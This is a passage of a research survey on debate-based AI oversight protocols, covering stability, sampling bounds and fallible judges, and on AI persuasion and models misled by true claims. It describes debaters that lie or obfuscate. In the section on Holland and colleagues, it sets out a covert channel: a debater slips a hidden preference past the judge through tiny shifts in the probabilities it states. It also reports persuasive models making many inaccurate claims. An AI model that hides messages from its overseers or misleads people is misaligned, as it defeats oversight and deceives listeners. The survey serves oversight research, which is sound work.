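The protocol also has to protect an honest Alice from a lying Bob, and for this her argument must be stable. Suppose a bridge really is safe for heavy lorries, and she can argue for this in either of two ways:

- Three load tests each found it safe, and any two would be enough.
- The deck, the piers and the foundations are each strong enough, and the bridge needs all three.

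In both cases all three sub-claims are true. Now suppose each has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of coming out wrong. The argument from tests fails only if at least two go wrong, which has a probability of at most $1.5\varepsilon$. The argument from parts fails if any one goes wrong, which can have a probability of up to $3\varepsilon$.

A decomposition is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong,

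$$P(\text{the conclusion flips})\;\le\;\rho\,\varepsilon$$

This has to hold for every $\varepsilon$, no matter how the errors coincide. The tests give $\rho=1.5$ and the parts give $\rho=3$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, flipping a quarter of the favourable ones produces an even split, so $\rho$ is 4.

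The stakes grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round. The table shows what Alice earns in a debate with one split when she argues from the load tests and the stakes are set for $\rho=1.5$.

| Bob's probabilities | Initial reward | After the split | Human judgment | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the bridge and for each test | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 40% for the bridge, 60% for each test | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
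| 40% for the bridge, 100% for each test | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |

In the second row, Bob keeps his lie consistent by supposing that tests fail in pairs, and people catch him at the end. In the third, he tells the truth about the tests and contradicts what he said about the bridge. In both cases he loses more than he would have by being honest from the start.

If Alice argues from the parts with the same stakes, Bob can get away with lying. He spreads one large lie over three small ones by giving the bridge 40% and each part 80%, assuming that the parts never fail together. These figures are consistent, and people catch him in an error of only 20 points. Alice earns $0.18+0.20=0.38$, which is less than the 0.44 she would have earned against an honest opponent.

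Setting the stakes for $\rho=3$ fixes this but shrinks the reward for a correct answer to 0.11. In a debate with ten splits, the reward would be about 1/86 of the final stakes when $\rho$ is 1.5 and about 1/177,000 when it is 3. The number of debates needed for training to get a useful signal grows similarly, from roughly 58 to 59,049. Ten three-way splits also produce 59,049 bottom-level claims, so for an argument in which every part must hold, training would do no better than if Bob challenged sub-claims at random.

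Alice can sometimes make a fragile argument stable by adding evidence. A programmer whose code depends on every line can supply many overlapping tests, so that Bob can doubt any one of them and still think the code probably works. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) report a proof that, for the first version of the protocol, enough independent pieces of evidence always allow a stable argument by majority vote. The judge then needs some reason to think the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they are.

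Alice also has to know the answer to every sub-claim that might come up. Irving explained to another commenter that without this condition, any argument could be made stable by extending the problem to artificial values, a trick that works badly with human judgment. The extended problem would contain plenty of overlapping evidence, but she wouldn't know the answers.

### What the guarantee leaves out

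The guarantee for Bob is an average over questions. Alice may still win particular debates with false answers, and the proof shows only that lying doesn't benefit her on average. In the final result, if both players respond well enough to each other, Alice answers correctly with a probability of more than $1-5\epsilon$. Setting this bound at 95% requires an $\epsilon$ of 1%. With ten splits and $\rho=1.5$, she would then need a stable argument for all but about one question in 8,650, and would have to know the answers to all of that argument's sub-claims equally often.

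Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. An honest Alice can use the same approach against any opponent, but Bob's probabilities only have to withstand the objections that this particular Alice can raise, so he has to adapt if training changes her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Researchers have since begun training systems to play the two roles.

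They describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but this is true only in a loose sense. With $q$ sub-claims per split, $d$ rounds and a question of length $n$, the proof limits the size of his computation to about

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

steps, each of which may consult Alice's strategy. Here $\eta$ is the extra reward that a lying Alice might still collect on average. With three sub-claims, ten rounds, $\rho=1.5$ and $\eta$ at a twentieth of the reward for a correct answer, this comes to about 460 billion times $n$, leaving out constant factors. Checking all 59,049 bottom-level claims would be far less work.

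In deeper debates the comparison can reverse, because each extra round multiplies the number of claims by 3 but Bob's limit by only about 2.25. A trained Bob might also need much less computation than the proof allows. The protocol reduces the human work to one judgment per debate, but the theorem doesn't show that it saves computation on arguments of ordinary size.

The protocol also does not correct mistakes that people make consistently. A commenter asked what would happen if raters always found claims with a positive tone more probable. Irving answered that debate is a faster way to evaluate a very large computation built from human judgments, so if those judgments share a bias, the full computation may already give an unsafe answer. He was particularly concerned about using such methods to automate safety research, since people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

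### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who ran into the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the technical work impressed her, but she didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and believed it would be changed, but the July 2026 version still has it.

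She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had given. She had always seen the difficulty as getting a judge to accept true arguments, since a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, suggested that the result might have left her view unchanged because she already knew this, and that it should matter more to people who didn't.

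Both points seem right. Prover-estimator debate stops debaters from gaining by obfuscated arguments, even if no one recognises them, and it still rewards honest arguments that are stable. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. Irving agreed with Barnes's comment, and the post says the work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

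Barnes also thought the stability condition in the first version was very strong, because it seemed to rule out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition allows errors to grow by a factor of $\rho$ at each level, so such a proof now qualifies if $\rho$ is large enough. In practice her objection still holds, because a large $\rho$ eliminates the computational savings that made the protocol useful.

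She saw two ways obfuscation might be manageable. It might seldom come up, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to build for most false claims or because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. She thought there were clear exceptions, such as a system that has learned to translate a language without seeing a translation, but they may be rare. Alternatively, a better protocol might detect whether the debaters would know where to find a flaw if an argument had one.

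Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses another specific theorem, while the judge sees only the debate. A dishonest debater can present a different valid proof, so checking each step doesn't settle the question. The honest debater has to explain why an author would naturally choose one proof over another, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

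Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that arguments might fall into two groups. Some, like mathematical proofs, depend on every step, and a computer could check them using a language such as Lean. Others rest on a lot of imprecise evidence, and prover-estimator debate could handle those. Many arguments don't fit neatly into either group. An engineer's case for a dam may combine exact calculations with estimates of how the soil will behave, and fail if any one of them is wrong. In 2025 it was still an open question whether any protocol could safely accept such arguments. A 2026 lower bound on what judges can learn by sampling is relevant to that question.

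## Which arguments a judge can check by sampling, 2026

Someone who can't find the flaw in an argument can still pick a step at random and ask a person to check it. Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that random checks are enough only if the argument is short or fails only when many of its steps are wrong. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) build a debate protocol on random checks and calculate how many an argument needs. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, no other way of consulting human judgment needs far fewer.

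### Choosing what to check

Suppose Alice, an AI system, has written a social science paper that depends on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees beforehand that the assumption is justified if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Deciding whether a paper is sound is itself difficult, so the debate proceeds in stages:

1. Alice says whether the claim is true.
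2. She splits it into sub-claims, here one for each paper, and says which are true. Under the agreed rule, here a majority vote, her answers must lead to the conclusion she gave.
3. Bob, a second AI system, calculates how easily errors in her answers could reverse the conclusion. If the result is above a limit set in advance, she loses at once.
4. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice splits that one in turn.
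5. After a fixed number of splits, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer to it.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking one she is wrong about.

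If she says that 50 papers support it, one mistake is enough to reverse the conclusion, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol lets him avoid this by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The calculation in step 3 uses a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written $\rho$, which is the same as the stability measure in prover-estimator debate. Call a set of Alice's answers sensitive if reversing all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each answer $i$ a weight $t_i$ so that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1, and he uses as little weight as possible:

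$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every sensitive set }B$$

This is a linear program, a standard problem of minimising or maximising a sum under linear constraints. Bob then picks answer $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, so he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking an answer from any given sensitive set.

For example, suppose a bridge is safe if its foundations are sound and at least two of three load tests were accurate. Alice says that the foundations are sound and all three tests were accurate. The foundations alone are a sensitive set, and so is any pair of tests. Bob gives the foundations a weight of 1 and each test a weight of ½, so $\rho=2.5$. He therefore picks the foundations 40% of the time and each test 20% of the time. If the bridge is unsafe, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a wrong answer. If he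 chose evenly among the four, his chance could be only 25%.

No other way of choosing guarantees more than 40%. Every linear program has a partner with the same optimal value, and here the partner describes how a liar could best hide her errors. It gives each sensitive set $B$ a weight $w_B$:

$$\rho=\max\sum_B w_B\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_B\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{B\ni i}w_B\le 1\ \text{ for every answer }i$$

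Suppose Alice gives a wrong answer about the foundations 40% of the time, and otherwise gives wrong answers about two of the three tests, choosing each pair 20% of the time. Her conclusion is then always false, but each of her four answers is wrong only 40% of the time, so Bob has a 40% chance of finding an error whichever one he checks.

The table shows how $\rho$ changes with the number of papers that Alice says support the assumption.

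| Papers said to support it | Errors needed to reverse the majority | $\rho$ | Chance that one check finds an error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 | 35% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Li and colleagues use the round figure of 4 for a two-thirds majority, which is exact when the number of papers is very large.

When an argument needs every step, $\rho$ equals the number of steps. The obfuscated argument that a 617-digit number is prime had 1,024 steps, so its $\rho$ is 1,024. A random check finds the false step one time in 1,024, as often as the honest debater found it by guessing.

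Alice could try to hide this fragility by splitting the range in half ten times. Each split has a $\rho$ of 2 and would pass a limit of 4, but Bob's chance of following the flaw halves each time, so after ten splits it is again 1 in 1,024.

### Why a false answer gets caught

Suppose that Alice's current claim is false and that $\rho$ now stands for the limit on sensitivity. If she exceeds the limit, she loses. Otherwise, let $B$ be the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly. This set can't be empty, because correct answers to all the sub-claims would have led to the correct conclusion. Reversing exactly the answers in $B$ would make them all correct and reverse her conclusion, so $B$ is sensitive. Its total weight is therefore at least 1, while the weight of all her answers together is at most $\rho$, so

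$$P(\text{Bob picks from }B)=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}t_i}{\sum_i t_i}\ge\frac1\rho$$

If he does pick from $B$, Alice has to defend another false answer in the next round. The same reasoning applies there, whatever she has said so far. After $d$ rounds, the chance that she is still defending a false answer, or has already lost, is at least

$$\frac1\rho\times\frac1\rho\times\dots\times\frac1\rho=\rho^{-d}$$

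At the end, a person judges the remaining claim, and she loses if her answer to it is false.

With a limit of 4 and five rounds, a debate has at least a 1 in $4^5$ (1,024) chance of catching a false answer. To catch it 95% of the time, the developers would have to run about 3,070 debates, each needing one human judgment. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, an exhaustive search would need $99^5$ judgments, or about 9.5 billion.

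An honest Alice wins every debate if she can find an argument that stays within the limit at every split and if she can answer every sub-claim that comes up. Prover-estimator debate needs similar conditions, and the computation it needs also grows with $\rho^d$. But its guarantee for Bob holds only on average, while the new protocol's guarantee holds for each question. The new protocol also doesn't require Bob to adapt to Alice's strategy, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

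Bob's calculation can still be large, because an argument with thirty sub-claims has about a billion sets of answers that might be sensitive. But for a simple rule such as a majority vote, the weights are obvious.

### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues prove that nobody can check such arguments with many fewer queries. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker who sees the whole argument, can question Alice freely and may ask for $m$ human judgments, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose that Alice's conclusion is true and every split in her argument has a $\rho$ of at least some number, such as 4.

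Suppose someone secretly changes some of the human judgments, using the liar's plan to choose a sensitive set of sub-claims at the top, then doing the same for each sub-claim in that set, and so on down to the bottom. The changes always reverse the conclusion, but each judgment has at most a $\rho^{-d}$ chance of being changed. The checker therefore has at most an $m\rho^{-d}$ chance of asking about a changed judgment. If it asks about none of them, it sees what it would have seen without the changes.

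A checker that is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in both situations therefore needs

$$m\ge(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$$

judgments. With $\rho^d=1{,}024$ and a 5% error rate, this is at least 922, so the 3,070 debates are within a factor of four of the minimum.

The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different. If 99 sub-claims all depended on the same question, one answer would settle them. The proof also treats human judgment as a black box, so answers to some questions give no information about the answers to others. Real judgments are related. A reviewer who finds invented data in one paper has reason to doubt other papers from the same laboratory, and a checker who knows this might need fewer queries. The bound applies to one particular argument, and Alice may have a sturdier one for the same conclusion.

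The bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's. If Bob could predict human judgment and had time to examine all 9.5 billion claims, the judge would need only one human judgment, as in the 2023 protocol. The theorem therefore limits how much searching Bob can avoid, but does not settle how little work a person might have to do.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts only what the judge reads. As in the 2023 protocol, Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob names a wrong step. The judge reads the step's location, its result and the two inputs it used. For a million steps, the location takes 20 bits and the other values take 3, so the judge reads 23 bits.

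They prove that for every problem a debate of polynomial length can settle, the judge needs to read only a fixed multiple of $\log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the input. If the answer depends on the whole input, he must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits and lets each one determine where he looks next has fewer than $2^\ell$ places he could ever look, so if $\ell$ is below $\log_2 n$, some part of the input would never matter. Choosing places at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

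Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a judge needs only about 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem is. That figure is a minimum, and their method uses 43 queries if the computation takes $n^2$ steps on an $n$-bit input. Both numbers are small, and finding the wrong step is the harder problem. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the debater Bob always finds the wrong step. That assumption fails for obfuscated arguments, however little the judge has to read.

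### True conclusions with fragile arguments

The sampling protocol rejects true conclusions that have only fragile arguments. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, an honest Alice reports this and loses, because one error would reverse her conclusion. If exactly 49 do, she can't safely argue that the assumption is unjustified, for the same reason. When she loses because her argument is fragile, the judge learns nothing about whether her conclusion is true.

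Li and colleagues defend this restriction by saying that people should distrust an argument that depends heavily on single pieces of evidence when each piece rests on imprecise human judgment. Small doubts about each step do add up, as in the contract with 1,000 clauses. But the steps of a mathematical proof can be far more reliable than human judgments, and honest arguments about physics or dams may also depend on every step.

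Li and colleagues ask whether any protocol can overcome this limit. Bob might use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or exploit the limits on her computing power. A protocol might also stop treating human judgment as a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that methods like Shamir's could be adapted to people, but some weaker assumption about human judgment might be enough.

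### Sampling without a second debater

Bob's part in the new protocol is a calculation followed by a random choice, so the judge could run it as an ordinary program. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), any debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a one-prover protocol with the same guarantees.

*How to Avoid Debate* starts with one prover, because debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and one is truthful. It considers computations whose result stays the same even if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers change. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question and answer. It sends the judge a short code computed from the record, which prevents it from changing the record later, and a cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to its conclusion. The judge then picks $2/\varepsilon$ of the recorded answers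 at random and compares them with real human judgments.

If Alice's conclusion is false, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of her answers must be wrong. The chance that the judge's sample misses them all is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}<e^{-2}\approx 13.5\%$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 1%, he needs 200 checks, whether the record has ten thousand answers or ten billion. The protocol assumes that Alice can't break the cryptography.

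This kind of sampling is equally likely to pick any answer. In a five-level argument where every true claim has 66 supporting papers out of 99, a liar could reverse the conclusion by changing about 0.015% of the answers at the bottom, so about one check in 6,700 would find an error. Bob's weighted choices find an error in at least one of about every 880 debates, because he looks only at answers that matter to the conclusion. He also lets Alice develop one branch at a time, whereas the single prover has to work out and record all 9.5 billion answers.

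*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making more tasks robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes individual answers more reliable, but it doesn't fix an argument that needs every step. The 1,000-clause contract is acceptable only if every clause is. If five people vote on each clause, changing three of the 5,000 votes can reverse the result. That is a smaller fraction than one in 1,000, so a judge who samples single votes would need more checks than before.

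A different protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* lets the judge check fragile computations with only one query, provided the answers follow a low-degree polynomial. A database can be extended to fit such a polynomial, but the judge's query would then usually fall between the original entries, on a question that people can't answer.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes the cryptography. The judge saves the AI system's state after it has worked out its record, asks about one entry, then restores the saved state and asks about another. The system can't adjust its second answer to fit its first, because the restored state contains no trace of the first. This guarantee holds even if the system has unlimited computing power, but it fails if the system can store information somewhere the judge doesn't reset. Cross-examination used saved copies for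 a similar purpose.

In a small test, Guan and colleagues used an image classifier in place of human judgment. Their judge made a median of about 76 queries to check computations that involved up to 67 million queries. The computations were designed to be robust, so the test doesn't show how often real tasks are robust.

### Judges who make mistakes

These protocols mostly treat human judgments as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead models a person who can make mistakes while checking. For example, a conference organiser looks for conflicts in a schedule by checking one of its 100 requirements at random. If there is a conflict, she has at least a 1% chance of finding it. She needs 299 such checks to catch a bad schedule 95% of the time. But if she wrongly fails 1% of the requirements that are met, a good schedule passes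 all 299 checks only 5% of the time.

The same problem affects the repeated debates of Li and colleagues. If people wrongly reject one true claim in a thousand, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 3,070 debates, so the developers couldn't treat a single loss as proof that she was lying. They would have to compare how often she loses with how often people make mistakes, which takes many more debates.

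Splitting up a review can still help, because people make fewer mistakes on small checks. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by checking a matrix multiplication, using assumed figures for how demanding each task is. In their example, five small random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort does not.

Debaters also have to learn what the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who see the judge's verdict on each question but never the right answer. In one example, the same question keeps coming up, and one debater, Alice, has two arguments for her answer. If she uses the sound one, the judge reaches the right answer whatever the other debater, Bob, says, but if she uses the other, the judge accepts whichever answer Bob supports.

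Earlier theory scores Bob by how many debates he loses. In the worst case, Alice gives the right answer and the sound argument every time, so Bob loses every debate whatever he does. Always agreeing with her therefore scores as well as any other strategy. But if Alice chooses at random, one time in four she starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument, and if Bob always agrees, she can repeat the mistake forever. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses Bob could have avoided. Under this score, he objects every time, and Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before settling on the right answer.

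In another example, opposed debaters may be wrong half the time even with this better scoring, while debaters who work together make at most one mistake. The cooperating opponent still raises objections, but chooses those from which both debaters will learn the most about the judge.

Lechner and colleagues also find that, for some problems, debaters who would make $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge make on the order of $d\times k$ mistakes if $k$ of the verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers apart from $k$ errors, it makes about $k$ mistakes plus smaller terms. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore produce a system that is wrong much more often.

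### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, debaters can choose which true things to say and how to frame them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater who wins honestly but uses this freedom for another purpose. They apply the idea to the 2023 protocol in which Alice states the probability of each human answer and the judge tolerates small errors.

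Suppose Alice wants to tell the judge something unrelated to the question, such as which of two companies she favours. Whenever the true probability is 50%, she says 50.1% if she favours one company and 49.9% if she favours the other. Both figures differ from the true probability by less than the 0.17 percentage points the judge tolerates in the simplest case, so Bob can't win by objecting. But after a million such steps, someone who counts the "yes" answers in the transcript could tell which company she favours about 98% of the time. Holland and colleagues show that the information she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when each round reveals very little.

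They suggest having Bob look for errors that consistently lean in the same direction over many rounds, which gives Alice less room to mislead but makes more work for the judge. This limits only the strategy they studied. Alice could still choose, from several sound arguments for the right answer, the one that gives the judge the impression she wants.

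## Tests of true but selective or unchecked claims, 2018 to 2026

In 1954 the American tobacco industry sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It emphasised research that suited the industry and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a simulation to test whether this method could work on an audience that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

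### Real studies, chosen by a propagandist

The scientists in the simulation compare two treatments. Suppose the old one cures 50% of patients and the new one 55%. The scientists know only that the new treatment's rate is either 55% or 45%, and each starts with a random degree of confidence in it. In every round, those who think it is probably better try it on a fixed number of patients, such as ten. The others keep using the old treatment, which gives them no new information. All of them then update their confidence using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with. A run ends when every scientist is more than 99% sure that the new treatment is better, or when they have all given up on it.

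Policymakers run no studies. They start out giving the new treatment at most a 50% chance of being better, then update their beliefs using results from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and sends the policymakers only those in which the new treatment cured fewer than half of the patients. He doesn't invent results or influence the scientists.

In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly settle on the new treatment while the policymakers become nearly certain that the old one is better. Without the propagandist, the policymakers lag only slightly behind the scientists.

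With ten patients per study, about 26% of studies make the new treatment look worse when it is actually better. A typical misleading study nearly halves the odds that the new treatment is better, while a study with an average result raises them by only 22%. If there are 20 scientists, the propagandist has about five misleading results to pass on each round. A policymaker who receives these and also hears directly from ten of the scientists moves away from the truth on average, and would have to hear from at least 16 to move towards it.

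Some of the propagandist's power comes from repetition, because a policymaker may hear about the same study from both him and the scientist who ran it, and count it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulation without this double counting, the results were similar but the propagandist was weaker. In the example, hearing from nine of the 20 scientists would then be enough.

Adding honest scientists to a field can leave a policymaker further from the truth. If the field has ten scientists and she hears from all of them, her beliefs move towards the truth on average. If it grows to 20 and she still has time to hear from only ten, she hears about the other ten scientists' work only when it is misleading, and her beliefs move away from the truth.

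Study size matters a great deal. The table shows how often a study favours the old treatment by chance. It also shows, with double counting, what share of the scientists a policymaker must hear from directly to move towards the truth on average.

| Patients per study | Studies that favour the old treatment | Scientists she must hear from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Even all of them aren't enough |
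| 10 | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 13% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | Less than 0.01% |

Larger differences between the treatments also protect her. If the new treatment cures 70% of patients, only 5% of ten-patient studies favour the old one. When there is money for only 100 patients per round, the simulated policymakers do better if two scientists treat 50 patients each than if ten scientists treat ten each.

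The propagandist can also pay for his own studies and publish only those he likes, which works best when each study is as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, he could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish the roughly 450 in which the new treatment failed, whereas a single large study would almost certainly favour the treatment. But passing on other people's results costs less and is often more effective, especially in a large field that runs small studies.

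A long scientific debate can help the propagandist too. Earlier simulations had found that scientists who share results slowly are less likely to settle on the wrong answer. But slow sharing also prolongs the debate, which gives the propagandist more time if he is winning over the policymakers.

Journalists can unintentionally slow policymakers' progress towards the truth. In one version of the simulation, a journalist reports one result for each side every round. The policymakers still move towards the truth, because the results that favour the better treatment are stronger on average, but much more slowly than if the journalist had reported everything. This journalist leaves out most of the evidence on the stronger side, whereas two opposed advocates in the diamond auction would have corrected each other by naming every sign between them.

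None of these policymakers accounts for the propagandist's selection of results. Suppose one of them gives the new treatment a 25% chance of being better, and 20 scientists each try it on ten patients. The propagandist sends her five of the results, three with four cures and two with three. If she updates on these alone, her confidence falls to 2%. If she also knows how many studies there were and his rule for choosing which results to send, she can infer that the treatment cured at least half of the patients in each of the other 15, and her confidence should rise to 89%.

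Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might adjust how they update their beliefs along these lines, but leave this to future work. They also warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided. Their simulation shows that selective sharing could have delayed action on smoking, and historians who studied the industry's documents provide the evidence that it did.

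### More claims than anyone could check

The simulated policymakers know that every result they see is genuine. Someone arguing about politics also has to decide which claims are true, usually without time to look them up.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with language models about political issues. They used 19 models and 707 issues. In each conversation, the model tried to win the person over to a position the researchers had chosen. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

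The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight styles of persuasion. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values moved opinions less than either.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used language models to count and check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. The models' ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight styles, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions.

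About 81% of the claims were accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive often made it less accurate. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The listener therefore heard around 16 accurate claims and ten inaccurate ones, instead of at most about eight and two.

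The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it was no more persuasive. They also didn't find that false claims added to persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. Models told to keep producing facts may simply make more mistakes. More persuasive models weren't always less accurate. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

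*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems directly with human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners, who weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. On ten British policy issues, AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did and 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament. It also moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions.

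The debaters had picked the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Many returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The researchers also tested AI that had to write about as slowly and as briefly as the debaters.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Factual claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
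| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4 to 5 | – |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | About 12 | No difference |
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | 4.1 points more |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI is more persuasive because it can deliver more information more quickly. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. Coaching also led the debaters to make about 54% more claims without a clear gain in persuasion.

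Listeners were largely unable to tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

Conversations in the policy experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. Even at one minute per claim, checking 37 claims would take 37 minutes. This is a mild form of the third kind of failure, because any one claim would have been easy to check, but there were too many to check in the time available.

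The experiments don't show that AI persuaded people because they lacked time to check its claims. Slowing the AI down gave listeners more time per claim, but also fewer claims. With more claims, people may have been more likely to hear one that mattered to them, or may have taken the long list as a sign of a strong case. Researchers could test the effect of checking time by presenting the same claims to two groups and giving only one group time to look them up, but neither set of experiments did so.

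It is also unclear how many listeners were misled, because opinions about a policy depend on values as well as facts, and nobody knows what an ideal listener would have concluded from these conversations. True claims are evidence, so they may have justified some of the change in opinion. But each AI argued for an assigned side and, like the clever arguer, could leave out whatever favoured the other side. An ideal listener would have allowed for that. The experiments also don't show how much of the change would remain if a second AI had argued the opposite case.

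When the researchers contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. In the last experiment, AI led people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control conversation did, and professional fundraisers led them to give about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

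### Language models that read true fragments

True statements can mislead a language model even though it can reread everything it was given in seconds. Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TruthTrap* by giving models questions with hints that were factually correct but misleading. The models chose the option the hint favoured up to 77% of the time. They often misjudged the hints when they saw them alone, but still relied on them in their answers.

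*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models acting as news analysts. Each read a feed of posts about one of six events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Sydney café siege. The posts drew on tweets that an existing dataset labelled as true or as non-rumours. The researchers had selected and arranged them to suggest a particular rumour without stating it as fact.

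One rumour was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the first person killed in the Charlie Hebdo attack. The posts placed him at the scene near the start and later reported his death. They didn't specify who died first, but a model concluded that he did. In another case, the number 13 appeared near reports about hostages, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

Hu and colleagues ran each model five times on every rumour and measured how often it accepted the rumour. On average, commercial models accepted the rumours 74.4% of the time, and models that anyone can download accepted them 70.6% of the time. Rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku.

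Further review helped little. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) report that the different groups of models still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of 1,090 rumours when a majority vote among five readers decided. When another model judged each rumour after seeing the feed and all five reports, it accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. The five readers had all seen the same posts, so their agreement wasn't independent evidence. As Holland and colleagues point out, a correct verdict in a debate doesn't determine what else the judge takes from it, so even a judge who gets the answer right may be influenced in other ways.

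*Lying with Truths* concludes that better reasoning makes models easier to mislead, but the evidence is mixed. Asking two small models to reason step by step raised their acceptance rates on one event from 67.8% to 70.9% and from 77.0% to 81.7%. But among OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the full-sized model accepted 65.9% of rumours, while the smallest accepted 85.5%.

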